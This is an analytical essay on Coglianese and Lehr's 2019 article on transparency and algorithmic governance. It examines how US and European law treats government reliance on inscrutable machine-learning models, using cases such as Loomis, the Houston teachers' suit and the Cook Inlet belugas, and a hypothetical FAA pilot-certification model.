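# Coglianese and Lehr's "Transparency and Algorithmic Governance" and the debate over explaining government algorithms

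## The article and its two kinds of transparency

Government agencies in the United States use machine learning to pick tax returns for audit, direct food inspectors to particular restaurants and sort the mail. Machine learning is a family of methods in which a program learns from data how to combine inputs into predictions, instead of following a formula that a person specified. The predictions are often more accurate than those of older statistical methods, but it can be hard to explain in plain words how a model used someone's records to make a forecast about that person. This difficulty, known as inscrutability, is in tension with the legal expectation that officials act openly and give reasons.

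In "Transparency and Algorithmic Governance" (2019), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that agencies may lawfully rely on such models if they do so responsibly. Coglianese is a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs the Penn Program on Regulation. Lehr was a research affiliate of that programme and a law student at Yale. Their 2017 article "Regulating by Robot" was a wider survey of the legal questions that machine learning raises for agencies, and had room to cover open-government law only briefly. A discussion at a 2018 Duke Law School conference led them to write about that subject separately.

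The word "responsibly" excludes governments that hide their automation or rig a model. Coglianese and Lehr set these cases aside because officials can deceive the public without any algorithm. They also concede that many agencies probably lack the staff to design a model well, or even to ask a contractor the right questions.

### Who chooses how the variables combine

In an ordinary regression, a person does most of the thinking beforehand. An analyst who wants to predict a pilot's accident risk might choose two inputs and write down the form of the answer:

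predicted risk = a + (b × flight hours) + (c × age)

The computer then finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual results in past cases. This mathematical goal is called the objective function. Once the computer has found the three values, anyone can see from the formula how much an extra hour of flying changes the prediction.

A machine-learning program may have the same objective function, but people don't specify whether it should add hours to age, multiply them or combine them in some more unusual way. The program tries many combinations and keeps whatever predicts best. People still supply the data, choose the type of algorithm and tune its settings. They also validate the finished model by testing it on past cases held back from training, because accuracy on the training cases would show little about accuracy on new ones.

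Coglianese and Lehr use the random forest, one of the simpler methods, to show why the result is hard to describe. A single decision tree is a sequence of branching questions that an analyst can print out and follow. A random forest averages or otherwise combines the answers of hundreds or thousands of such trees, so reading one tree reveals almost nothing about how the forest predicts. Deep learning is even harder to describe. Even if an analyst finds the pattern behind a prediction, it may not supply a reason, because a pattern can be useful without being a cause. Coglianese and Lehr give the imagined example of a model in which the third letter of a taxpayer's surname helps to forecast fraud.

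### The pilot's licence

Most of the government uses that Coglianese and Lehr found in 2019 were advisory. For example, a model's output helped select restaurants to inspect, and a human inspector decided whether anything was wrong there. Coglianese and Lehr tested their argument on the harder, "outcome-determinative" uses, in which the algorithm's output is the sole justification for the government's action. A use still counts as determinative if an official signs off on the action without an independent reason to do so. Coglianese and Lehr also include cases where officials form their own view but act on it only when the model's output matches it. They reason that agencies that can satisfy the law in these cases can also do so where algorithms have a smaller role.

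Coglianese and Lehr's running example is a hypothetical change in how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies commercial pilots. The FAA now grants certificates under fixed rules on age, training, flight hours and test results. In the example, an applicant would instead sign a consent form, and the agency would run a model on her school and medical records, her social media posts and the flight-recorder data from her training. The model would predict whether she will fly safely, which is the outcome variable. She would get the certificate if her forecast risk fell below a threshold that officials had set.

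Such a system might well choose safer pilots than the current rules do. But an applicant who fails today can learn that she is forty hours short. If the model turned her down, the agency could give her the forecast, the threshold and the model's record in testing, but not an intuitive explanation of why her forecast was high.

### What government does, and why

Three bodies of law bear on that refusal. The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, which generally includes notice, some statement of reasons and a chance to respond. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions, and allows courts to set aside action that is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that it lacks a rational explanation. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)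 of 1966 gives anyone the right to request federal records, with nine exemptions, including one for trade secrets and confidential business information.

Coglianese and Lehr divide the duties these laws create into two kinds. Fishbowl transparency is the public's ability to look inside government and find out what officials are doing. It covers hearings, files, data and, where an agency uses an algorithm, the code. The name goes back to what became known as the "fishbowl memo", a 1983 memo on public access by William Ruckelshaus, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency. Its legal sources are FOIA, open-meeting statutes, and the APA's requirement that agencies publish proposed rules.

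Reasoned transparency means that the government gives reasons justifying what it did. It comes from due process and the APA's requirement that agencies explain their actions. Coglianese had already distinguished it from fishbowl transparency in a 2009 article on the Obama administration's open-government policy. A sound explanation, he wrote, applies normative principles to the facts and evidence that officials have gathered, and shows why they rejected the alternatives. A historian or journalist who asks why a policy came about wants different information, such as whether an official met a lobbyist. That information falls under fishbowl transparency, and in Coglianese's view it has no bearing on whether the official's reasoning was sound.

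If a reason is a justification rather than a history of how the decision was made, an agency may be able to justify relying on a model without retracing the model's calculations. Coglianese and Lehr do accept one link between the two kinds of transparency, which is that an agency cannot justify an action without disclosing the action and the facts and analyses behind it.

Computer scientists have a similar-looking pair of terms. They often use "transparency" for access to an algorithm's parameters and data, and "explainability" for the reasons why it reaches certain results. Coglianese and Lehr avoid these terms because they want to measure algorithms against the legal principles that apply to every administrative decision, whether or not a computer was involved. They also think the law could require an agency to explain why it adopted an algorithm, as well as how the algorithm works. For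 example, even if the FAA could fully explain its model for assessing pilots, it could still have to explain why it had given up flight tests.

### Two cases about secret scores

Courts had already faced secret algorithms when the article appeared. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of a man accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten on three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The developer also said that he had not designed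 the tool for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender noted in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The trial judge nevertheless cited the assessment when he ruled out probation. The two sentences totaled eleven years, including six in confinement.

The vendor, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. According to Coglianese and Lehr, they rejected the secrecy claim because Northpointe had released the list of variables. The scores were based on Loomis's own answers and his public criminal record, and he could check both for mistakes.

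This check is limited because a defendant can confirm that every answer on the form is right without knowing whether the formula treats those answers sensibly. The justices did limit how judges may use the scores and, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, observed that the state had not tested and calibrated the software for its own population. They also stressed that the score had not been decisive, because the trial judge had other grounds and said he would have passed the same sentence without it. The US Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

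The Houston teachers had less information to check and arguably more at stake. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered a "value-added" system that the software company SAS ran for the district. The system compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average, divided the difference by its standard error and sorted teachers into five ratings. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

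SAS withheld its code and method from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it never audited the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Mistakes were hard to correct even when someone found them. The district told teachers that correcting one score would require paying to reanalyze all of them, which might change other teachers' scores.

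Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the procedural due process claim go forward and dismissed the rest, including a claim that the system was irrational. Coglianese and Lehr describe this as a preliminary ruling that left open whether a jury might still side with the district. That is procedurally correct, but the opinion is stronger than their summary suggests. Smith drew on *Banks v. FAA* (1982), in which an appeals court ruled for two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests whose samples had been destroyed. That court held that due process required a chance to test the results independently, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Smith agreed with the teachers that the same rule covered their scores. Coglianese and Lehr say he left the jury to decide whether secret algorithms are compatible with due process, but the words they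 quote come from his sentence about the remedy, which is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The parties settled in October 2017, before any jury heard the case (Loewus, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*, 2017). The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not independently test, and it paid $237,000 towards the union side's legal costs (American Federation of Teachers, *Federal Suit Settlement*). The opinion therefore never became a final judgment, and it does not bind other courts.

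The two rulings are compatible. Loomis could inspect the inputs to his score, whereas a Houston teacher's score depended on the results of pupils across Texas, which no single teacher could see. Smith also read *Loomis* as a case about a "non-determinative factor". Coglianese and Lehr resist that reading in a footnote, noting that the Wisconsin justices did not mention the point when they ruled on secrecy. If Smith was right, however, *Loomis* offers little support for the determinative uses of algorithms that the article defends.

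### Whether the secrecy has anything to do with machine learning

COMPAS does not appear to use machine learning, and it is unclear whether the Houston system did. Coglianese and Lehr take this as support for their larger claim that secrecy is an old problem in government contracting, separate from the problem of inscrutability. A vendor can hide a simple formula as easily as a complex model. To reduce secrecy, an agency can write a contract that narrows or waives trade-secret protection, hold an open competition to design the algorithm, or hire people who can build it in-house. It can also bring in outside reviewers or invite public comment.

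Bloch-Wehba (2020), in *Access to Algorithms*, also argues that privatisation and automation now obstruct transparency more than technical sophistication does. But she counts Coglianese and Lehr among the scholars who see no real threat to transparency, and she thinks the contracting problem is serious in its own right. Governments buy these systems under agreements with sweeping protection for trade secrets, and the people the systems affect, who are often poor, have to contest them. Access law could shift some of that burden, because a journalist with no personal stake can also ask for the records.

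Access law has large gaps, though, which Bloch-Wehba describes in a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Transparency's AI Problem*. FOIA reaches only records that an agency "controls", and the code of a licensed product often stays under the vendor's control. Some governments promise vendors that they will not treat such tools as ordinary public records. In 2019 the US Supreme Court widened FOIA's exemption for confidential business information. The essay cites a study of 157 federal uses of AI, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. Coglianese and Lehr call contract reform a readily available remedy. Bloch-Wehba favours it too, but she wants legislation to back it. One example is a 2019 Idaho statute that bars builders and users of pretrial risk tools from invoking trade secrecy to block discovery in a criminal case.

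The best evidence on how much the public can obtain comes from Brauneis and Goodman, in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*. They filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six widely used predictive programs, to see whether a citizen could find out what policy judgements the programs contained and how well they worked. In almost every case, a citizen could not. Vendors and agencies made over-broad claims of trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman did not think genuine trade secrets were the main obstacle, because a meaningful account of a program seldom requires its code. Their remedy begins with governments creating proper records of an algorithm's purpose and of how they implemented and validated it.

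This finding supports Coglianese and Lehr's view that an agency can explain a model without publishing its source code. But it also weakens their case, because an agency would have to build its reasons from much the same records that Brauneis and Goodman ask for, and their requests rarely produced those records.

In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object in general to substituting explanation for disclosure. They write about the European Union's draft AI Act, but their argument applies here too. Disclosure lets outsiders see the algorithm itself, however imperfectly, whereas an explanation contains only what the holder of the secret chooses to tell, and outsiders cannot check it. Once officials and courts accept explanation as all that transparency requires, opening the black box starts to seem unnecessary, and vendors can more easily defend their secrecy. The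 paper cites the Dutch tax authorities, whose algorithm for childcare benefits disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. When families contested the results, officials told them that they could not see the algorithm's inputs.

An agency that behaved like that would also fail Coglianese and Lehr's test, because it gave no real reasons. The objection is stronger against an agency that publishes a fluent justification but relies on accuracy figures that only it or its vendor has seen.

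### Reasons that nobody can check

Coglianese and Lehr reply that most of what an agency needs to disclose is not secret. The outcome variable and the objective function express the government's own goal, so a vendor can rarely claim them as proprietary. If a vendor has added proprietary terms to the objective function, the agency can redact them and publish the rest. It can also release test results, and give people the data it holds about them, without revealing any code. If a court case depends on protected material, a judge can examine it in private. For a proposed rule, outside experts can review the model under non-disclosure agreements.

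These answers seem largely right for the decision to adopt a model. Critics can dispute the FAA's choice of outcome variable without reading any code, and they can dispute its test results if the agency describes the tests fully enough for others to repeat them.

They work less well for a person who contests her own score. In the Houston case, Smith defined accuracy narrowly, as whether SAS had applied its own formula properly, to the right data, with working software. A good overall record cannot establish this for one teacher, just as a laboratory's good record could not establish it for the controllers in *Banks*. Private review by a judge helps only if someone taking part can find the error, and in Houston a specialist with privileged access could not reproduce the scores. The judge would need an expert who works for the teacher, has access to the data and the running software, and is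 under an order to keep both confidential.

An agency can secure that kind of access most easily before it signs a contract, and Coglianese and Lehr advise agencies to settle at the same stage what the vendor may keep secret. Vendors may not accept such terms. After the Houston settlement, the president of the local union said the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard the court had set.

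## What the law accepts as a reason for an automated decision

To find out how much explanation US law requires, Coglianese and Lehr temporarily assume that anyone can have the model's code, data and settings. The model would still be inscrutable. They then ask whether an agency using such a model could pass each of three legal tests.

### The three tests

The loosest test comes from substantive due process, which protects people against irrational government action. Under this rational basis test, a court upholds a measure if it can conceive of a legitimate purpose that the measure might serve, even if the government never stated that purpose. The Houston teachers lost under this test. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency would pass it by disclosing the outcome variable and the objective function. In the pilot example, these would show that the FAA was trying to predict safe flying and that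 the program was minimizing errors in that prediction.

Procedural due process applies when the government decides about a particular person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people whose welfare payments New York had stopped, the Supreme Court said that the decision-maker should state reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full opinion. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, courts have decided how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful deprivation and the burden on the government. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that an agency would have to add three disclosures:

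- the input data it holds about the person, so that she can correct mistakes
- how often the model errs on test data
- proof that the program ran correctly in her case

For the proof, Coglianese and Lehr rely on methods described by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and his co-authors. An agency can publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed digital record of the model, before it decides any cases. It can later use a "zero-knowledge proof" to show that the sealed model produced a particular result, without revealing the model.

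Coglianese and Lehr expect the *Mathews* balance to favour machine learning, since an accurate model lowers the risk of error and automation lowers the cost. But their summary omits part of the test's second factor, the probable value of additional safeguards. An applicant could argue that an individual explanation is such a safeguard because it would help her find mistakes that an overall error rate does not reveal. Her argument becomes stronger if explanations become cheaper to produce, as Coglianese and Lehr expect. Due process could therefore come to require more than these three disclosures without any change in legal doctrine.

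The third test is arbitrary and capricious review under the APA. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for their actions. It ruled against a regulator that had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month, the Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. It said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

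Coglianese and Lehr infer that an agency must justify its model's purpose and design, validate the model, and show that it is using the model as intended. Design includes policy choices, so the FAA, for example, would have to explain how it had weighed refusing a safe pilot against certifying a dangerous one, and answer serious public comments about that. It would not have to give an intuitive explanation of any single forecast. Courts do not normally inquire into officials' mental processes, and Coglianese and Lehr see no reason to treat an algorithm's calculations differently.

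Coglianese and Lehr cite a count by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule as evidence of how lenient this review is. Vermeule found that the Supreme Court had applied the test in 64 cases since 1982 and that the agency won more than 90 per cent of them. But the Supreme Court chooses its cases, so the count is weak evidence of how agencies fare in the lower courts, where most challenges end.

### What a refused pilot would receive

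If the FAA's model turned an applicant down, she would receive:

- the outcome variable and objective function, with the agency's reasons for choosing them
- the school, medical, social media and flight-recorder data that the model used about her
- her forecast and the threshold
- the model's error rates on test data
- proof that the program ran correctly on her data

With this information, she could have her medical file corrected if it listed a condition she had never had, and then ask for a new forecast. She could also object to the threshold or to how the agency defined safe flying.

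She would still not know which of her records had raised the forecast, how they had combined, or whether more training would help. She would therefore find it hard to argue that the model had given weight to something irrelevant in her file. If the model misjudged one applicant in twenty, she could not tell whether it was wrong about her.

The APA separately requires agencies, in most cases, to give a "brief statement of the grounds" when they deny a written application. The FAA could say that her forecast exceeded the threshold, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as a ground or treat it as merely restating the refusal.

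### The beluga whales

The article's main example of a court accepting a forecast is *State of Alaska v. Jane Lubchenco* (2011), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Hunting had helped reduce the beluga whale population of Cook Inlet, near Anchorage, from an estimated 653 in 1994 to 347 in 1998. After hunting restrictions began in 1999, the National Marine Fisheries Service expected the population to grow by 2 to 6 per cent a year. Instead, counts up to 2008 showed that it fell by about 1.45 per cent a year.

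The Service built a statistical model of the whale population, ran more than ten thousand trials under different assumptions, and chose the version that best matched the counts. That version put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent within 50 years, 26 per cent within 100 and 70 per cent within 300. The Service listed the whales as endangered in 2008, and Alaska sued. One of the state's complaints was that the Service had chosen one of 31 possible models without explaining why.

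The judge upheld the listing because the Endangered Species Act requires the best available data and Alaska had not proposed a better method. Coglianese and Lehr emphasize that he did not ask why the model performed well or require anyone to replicate it. On their reading, he relied on peer review and predictive performance, both of which an agency could also show for an inscrutable model.

The opinion supports them less than this suggests, because the District of Columbia court did go through Alaska's objections to the model's assumptions. The judge accepted the estimate that the inlet could support 1,300 whales because it came from a documented survey in 1979. He accepted the long time horizons because belugas typically live past 60, so even a small population is unlikely to vanish within 50 years. When Alaska argued that the whales would need several years to start recovering, he replied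 that the model already allowed for the lag between birth and breeding. He also noted that 23 of the 31 versions of the model had unrealistic settings and served only to test it.

People had written each of these assumptions into the model and could defend it in a sentence or two. A random forest has no written-in assumption like the breeding lag for a judge to ask about. An agency that used a random forest could defend its data and tests, but it could not answer this kind of objection in the same way.

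The evidence of predictive performance was also fairly weak. The Service chose the model that fitted its existing counts, and nobody could test a 300-year forecast. The case suggests that a court may accept less validation than Coglianese and Lehr recommend if the model's assumptions make sense to the judge. Their argument, however, depends on courts accepting a model that nobody can describe if its validation is good enough.

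The Service also based the listing on more than the forecast. Any one of the statute's five grounds is enough to list a species, and the judge found that the Service had reasonably relied on all five, including damage to the whales' habitat and the danger of mass strandings.

### From automated decisions to advice

When Coglianese and Lehr extend their conclusion from algorithms that determine decisions to those that only advise officials, they assume that the officials have "sufficient independent reasons" for what they do. If officials do have such reasons, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But an official who nearly always follows a score may sincerely describe it as one factor among many. The agency may then see no need to validate the model, because a person supposedly made the decision, even though that person's own reasons added very little. Someone subject to such a decision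 could be worse off than under an openly automated system.

The article would count such a use as determinative, but this would be hard for an outsider to prove. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling on credit scoring. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rules simply by having an employee approve the result.

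The US Supreme Court has held that agencies generally have discretion over whom to inspect or investigate. An agency that uses a model to help choose targets therefore doesn't usually have to explain those choices to a court, unless someone can show unconstitutional discrimination.

### Deference since 2019

The Supreme Court has addressed deference several times since the article appeared, including in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary said he wanted a citizenship question on the 2020 census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court agreed that the evidence could have supported adding the question, but it rejected his reason as contrived. Records showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it.

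Coglianese and Lehr wrote that courts ordinarily look only at the reasons an agency offers. That is still the usual rule, but the census case shows that the exception for pretext matters. Suppose an agency said it had adopted a benefits model because it was accurate, but its emails showed that the aim was to cut the number of claimants. The agency could lose in court even if the model had excellent test results. Access to the emails would be a matter of fishbowl transparency, yet whether a court accepted the agency's reasons would depend on them.

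*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision affects whether an agency may use a model at all. For example, federal law requires the FAA to issue a pilot's certificate when it "finds, after investigation," that the person is qualified, and judges would now decide for themselves whether a model's forecast counts as such a finding. The decision does not directly affect how judges review a model's accuracy, because the Court left in place deference to agencies on facts and policy.

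In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to temporarily block a plan to reduce ozone pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the plan's limits on a cost analysis covering 23 states, but court orders then removed about half of those states from the plan. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states. An agency could face a similar objection if it validated a model on one population and then used it on another.

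A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court ruled for federal regulators who had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah, and told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reviews. The case concerned one environmental statute, but the opinion also restated the general rule that courts should review an agency's discretionary choices deferentially. Coglianese and Lehr can therefore still expect judges to defer on technical predictions. An agency is more open to challenge if its statute may not permit the model, or if it has ignored a specific objection to how the model works.

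### What deference encourages

Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges should ask for explanations and, by asking, influence what kinds of explanation developers produce. She suggests that an agency that relied on machine learning to predict a chemical's health effects or a threatened species' future might have to tell the court what data and type of model it used, the model's error rate, and "possibly" how the model arrived at its prediction. Coglianese and Lehr would require all of this except the last item.

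Deeks wants courts to work out the details case by case. For a rule, an account of the model as a whole may be enough. For a decision about one person, judges might want to know whether the result would have been different if she had been, say, ten years older. Deeks expects agencies to adopt explainable systems in advance if they think a court will ask such questions. She also suggests that judges may defer less when an agency has bought its black box from a company, because the prediction then rests on the company's expertise rather than the agency's. This could matter a great deal, since many federal systems come from vendors.

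Her proposal depends on cases reaching a judge. Wagner and Murillo (2021), in *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?*, explain why many may not. In a challenge to a rule, courts consider only objections that someone raised during the public comment period. If the rule uses a model that few outsiders understand, groups with little money drop out, and the agency faces fewer comments and a lower risk of being sued. Courts also pay more attention to the final rule than to how the agency built its model. An agency that writes down a careful procedure may increase its legal risk, because challengers can accuse it of violating it.

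Wagner and Murillo write about environmental and public-health regulation. Their argument is mostly about incentives, though they cite studies finding that business groups dominate the comment process. If they are right, the law does little to reward the responsible agency that Coglianese and Lehr have in mind. Such an agency may also avoid useful models, since courts seldom review a decision to do nothing.

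Wagner and Murillo think more legal duties could make this worse, because well-funded challengers would use them to attack the agency. They would instead have courts defer even more than now, but only to an agency that can show it involved experts and the public in the main choices. This seems a sensible amendment to the article's position, because agencies would have to earn the extra deference.

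### European courts

Public bodies in Europe have a general duty to give reasons, but scholars disagree about what that duty means for machine learning. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) write in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* that an administration must give all the factual and legal grounds for a decision, which is difficult because learning algorithms do not work directly with such grounds.

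Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, reads the duty as less demanding. A caseworker has to state the legal basis for a decision so that the person can appeal, but nobody asks how the caseworker's brain produced the decision. Slosser would hold a machine to the same standard, which is close to Coglianese and Lehr's view. But he concedes that this assumes officials' current explanations are good enough. He also is not defending full automation, since he would keep a senior official in charge, who would choose between a human's draft and a machine's without knowing which was which.

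The French Constitutional Council set stricter conditions in June 2018, several months before the article appeared. It allowed an agency to decide individual cases by algorithm alone, but only if the agency can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in her case. An agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and validation, or on one whose basic workings it has to keep secret. The FAA might avoid the ban on self-revising algorithms if it trained its model once, tested it and left it unchanged, but it would probably still fail to give the required explanation.

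In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that combined Dutch government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI only suggested whom to investigate, a kind of use that US courts seldom review. But the court held that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. A central reason was that the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the judges could not check how the system worked.

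The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Coglianese and Lehr guessed in a footnote that this might require roughly what their own account does. They cited an early commentary, according to which "a basic explanation of how the model is working" might be enough.

The Court of Justice interpreted the phrase in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision.

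The guess was partly right. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm, and a court can examine trade secrets in private. Coglianese and Lehr had also proposed private review. But a basic explanation of the model is not enough, because the company must tell the person how it used her data to reach the result. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

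Giving the refused pilot error rates and a copy of her file would not meet this standard. The FAA might meet it by telling her, for instance, that her forecast would have fallen below the threshold if she had flown another forty hours in training. It could find this out by changing the number of hours in the model's input and rerunning it, and it would not have to describe the model's calculations.

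## Whether tested accuracy can stand in for a reason

Under the European rule, the FAA would have to tell a refused pilot what in her records had counted against her. Coglianese and Lehr think an American agency can do without such an explanation. Their argument has three premises:

- Officials have to justify what they do, but they do not have to describe how they came to do it.
- Officials can justify acting on a tool's output by showing that the tool is accurate and that they used it properly.
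- Testing can show that a machine-learning model is accurate in this sense.

In support of the first premise, Coglianese and Lehr quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer: "Description is not justification." They add that an agency doesn't have to show that an input causes the outcome or even seems relevant. So it seems an agency could use the third letter of a taxpayer's surname in forecasting fraud, as long as the forecast was accurate.

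The premise seems sound, but when a caseworker refuses someone a benefit, the justification is still about the claimant, for example that her income in March was above the limit. "Our model is accurate, and it put you over the threshold" is instead a reason to trust the model. People accept this kind of reason when they take a doctor's advice without understanding the medicine behind it. Whether a government may rely on such a reason against someone who objects depends on the second premise.

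### The thermometer

Coglianese and Lehr defend that premise with an analogy in a footnote. If an inspector penalizes a business for storing food at an unsafe temperature, the government would generally need to show only that the thermometer is accurate and that the inspector used it correctly. If an agency can show the same about a model, they argue, it has given the reasons the law demands. They also argue that because an agency may write a rule that depends on readings from an air-quality monitor, it may write one that depends on an algorithm's predictions.

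But a thermometer measures what the rule prohibits, and the owner can check the reading with a second thermometer. The FAA's model would forecast accidents that have not happened. If the agency refuses an applicant, she never flies commercially, and nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Running the model again would only produce the same number. To check the forecast, she would need another from an independently built model or an assessment by a human examiner, and Coglianese and Lehr require neither.

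The analogy holds only in a weaker form. Governments often have to act on forecasts, as the Fisheries Service did with the beluga whales. But when nobody can check an individual prediction, the case for relying on it depends on the test results, so these have to be good. US courts may not require good test results. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge, citing earlier research on environmental models, that judges usually accept an agency's decision not to validate a model at all.

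### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose the FAA tests its model on 10,000 pilots it certified in the past, 200 of whom later had a serious accident. The numbers here are invented.

| | Had an accident | Flew safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Model would certify | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,470 pilots correctly, or 94.7 per cent. A program that certified everybody would be correct for about 98 per cent, because accidents are rare. The model is still more useful, since it would keep out 160 of the 200 dangerous pilots, although about three in four of the people it refuses would have flown safely.

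A refused applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them. The model may also work badly for a particular group without this showing in the averages. Suppose 100 of the pilots had trained in the armed forces, where flight recorders log data differently. If the model would refuse 40 of them, 39 of whom flew safely, the table would look the same.

The disclosures that Coglianese and Lehr require partly address this. The FAA could say that a quarter of the pilots it refused would have had accidents, compared with one in fifty of all pilots, and many people would find that persuasive. Fixed rules also keep out safe pilots, but those pilots know which rule they failed to meet. The error rates justify the FAA's policy much better than they explain its refusal of any one applicant.

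### Testing against past decisions

Whether an accident happened at least doesn't depend on an official's opinion. Coglianese and Lehr also mention a model that predicts whether someone is disabled, which would probably be tested against officials' past decisions. A high score would mean that the model agrees with those officials. If they were too strict with people in chronic pain, an accurate model would be too strict as well.

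Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the same warning about models trained on past decisions and adds that their accuracy can decline over time. A model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims may do badly on cases of long COVID.

Data on real outcomes have a different gap. The FAA has flying records only for pilots it certified, so it cannot test the model on the kind of applicant its old rules rejected.

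### The comparison with people

Defenders of algorithms reply that human officials make mistakes too, usually at a rate nobody has measured. Coglianese and Alicia Lai made this case in a 2022 article, "Algorithm vs. Algorithm". They reviewed research on fatigue, faulty memory, prejudice and errors in group decision-making, and argued that critics should compare a model with the human process it would replace rather than with an ideal.

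The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors asked in 2019 whether people apply a double standard to human and machine decisions. Human decision-makers cannot observe the workings of their own brains, and the reasons they give are often inaccurate. Zerilli and his co-authors therefore thought it unreasonable to demand a full account of a machine's inner workings.

This is a good answer to someone who wants every calculation explained, but the pilot wants to know only what in her record led to the refusal. A human examiner could normally tell her that. His answer might be incomplete, but she could hold him to it, for instance by showing that he had certified others with the same record. Zerilli and his co-authors concluded that an algorithm's decision should be justified in the same way as a person's, in terms of aims and reasons. An error rate does not obviously do that.

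Coglianese and Lehr reason that agencies should be able to satisfy due process because models have outperformed people "in other contexts". But performance in other contexts shows little about a particular agency's model. In 2020, David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed a more direct test, which they called prospective benchmarking. An agency would have people decide a random share of its cases and keep comparing the results with the algorithm's.

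The FAA could, for example, send one applicant in twenty to examiners who do not see the forecast. If these examiners refused far fewer people than the model did, the agency would have reason to investigate. It could also keep the forecasts for these applicants sealed and open them years later, to see how safely people had flown when the examiners approved them but the model would have refused them. That would partly fill the gap in the accident data. Comparing these examiners with a second group who did see the forecasts would show how far examiners defer to them.

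The comparison would require the FAA to let some people fly whom its own model rated as dangerous, and two applicants with the same record might get different answers by chance. Where there is no later outcome to check, as with disability, an independent panel would have to review the files on which the official and the model disagreed to determine which was wrong. Even so, the comparison would be much better evidence for the third premise than one test before the model goes into use.

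### What reasons do besides explain

Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure if reasons have other purposes. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four such purposes. Officials decide more carefully when they know they will have to defend the result. Reasons also help people challenge decisions, and they show respect for the human agency of both the official and the person affected. Finally, they strengthen the decision-maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when it comes with reasons.

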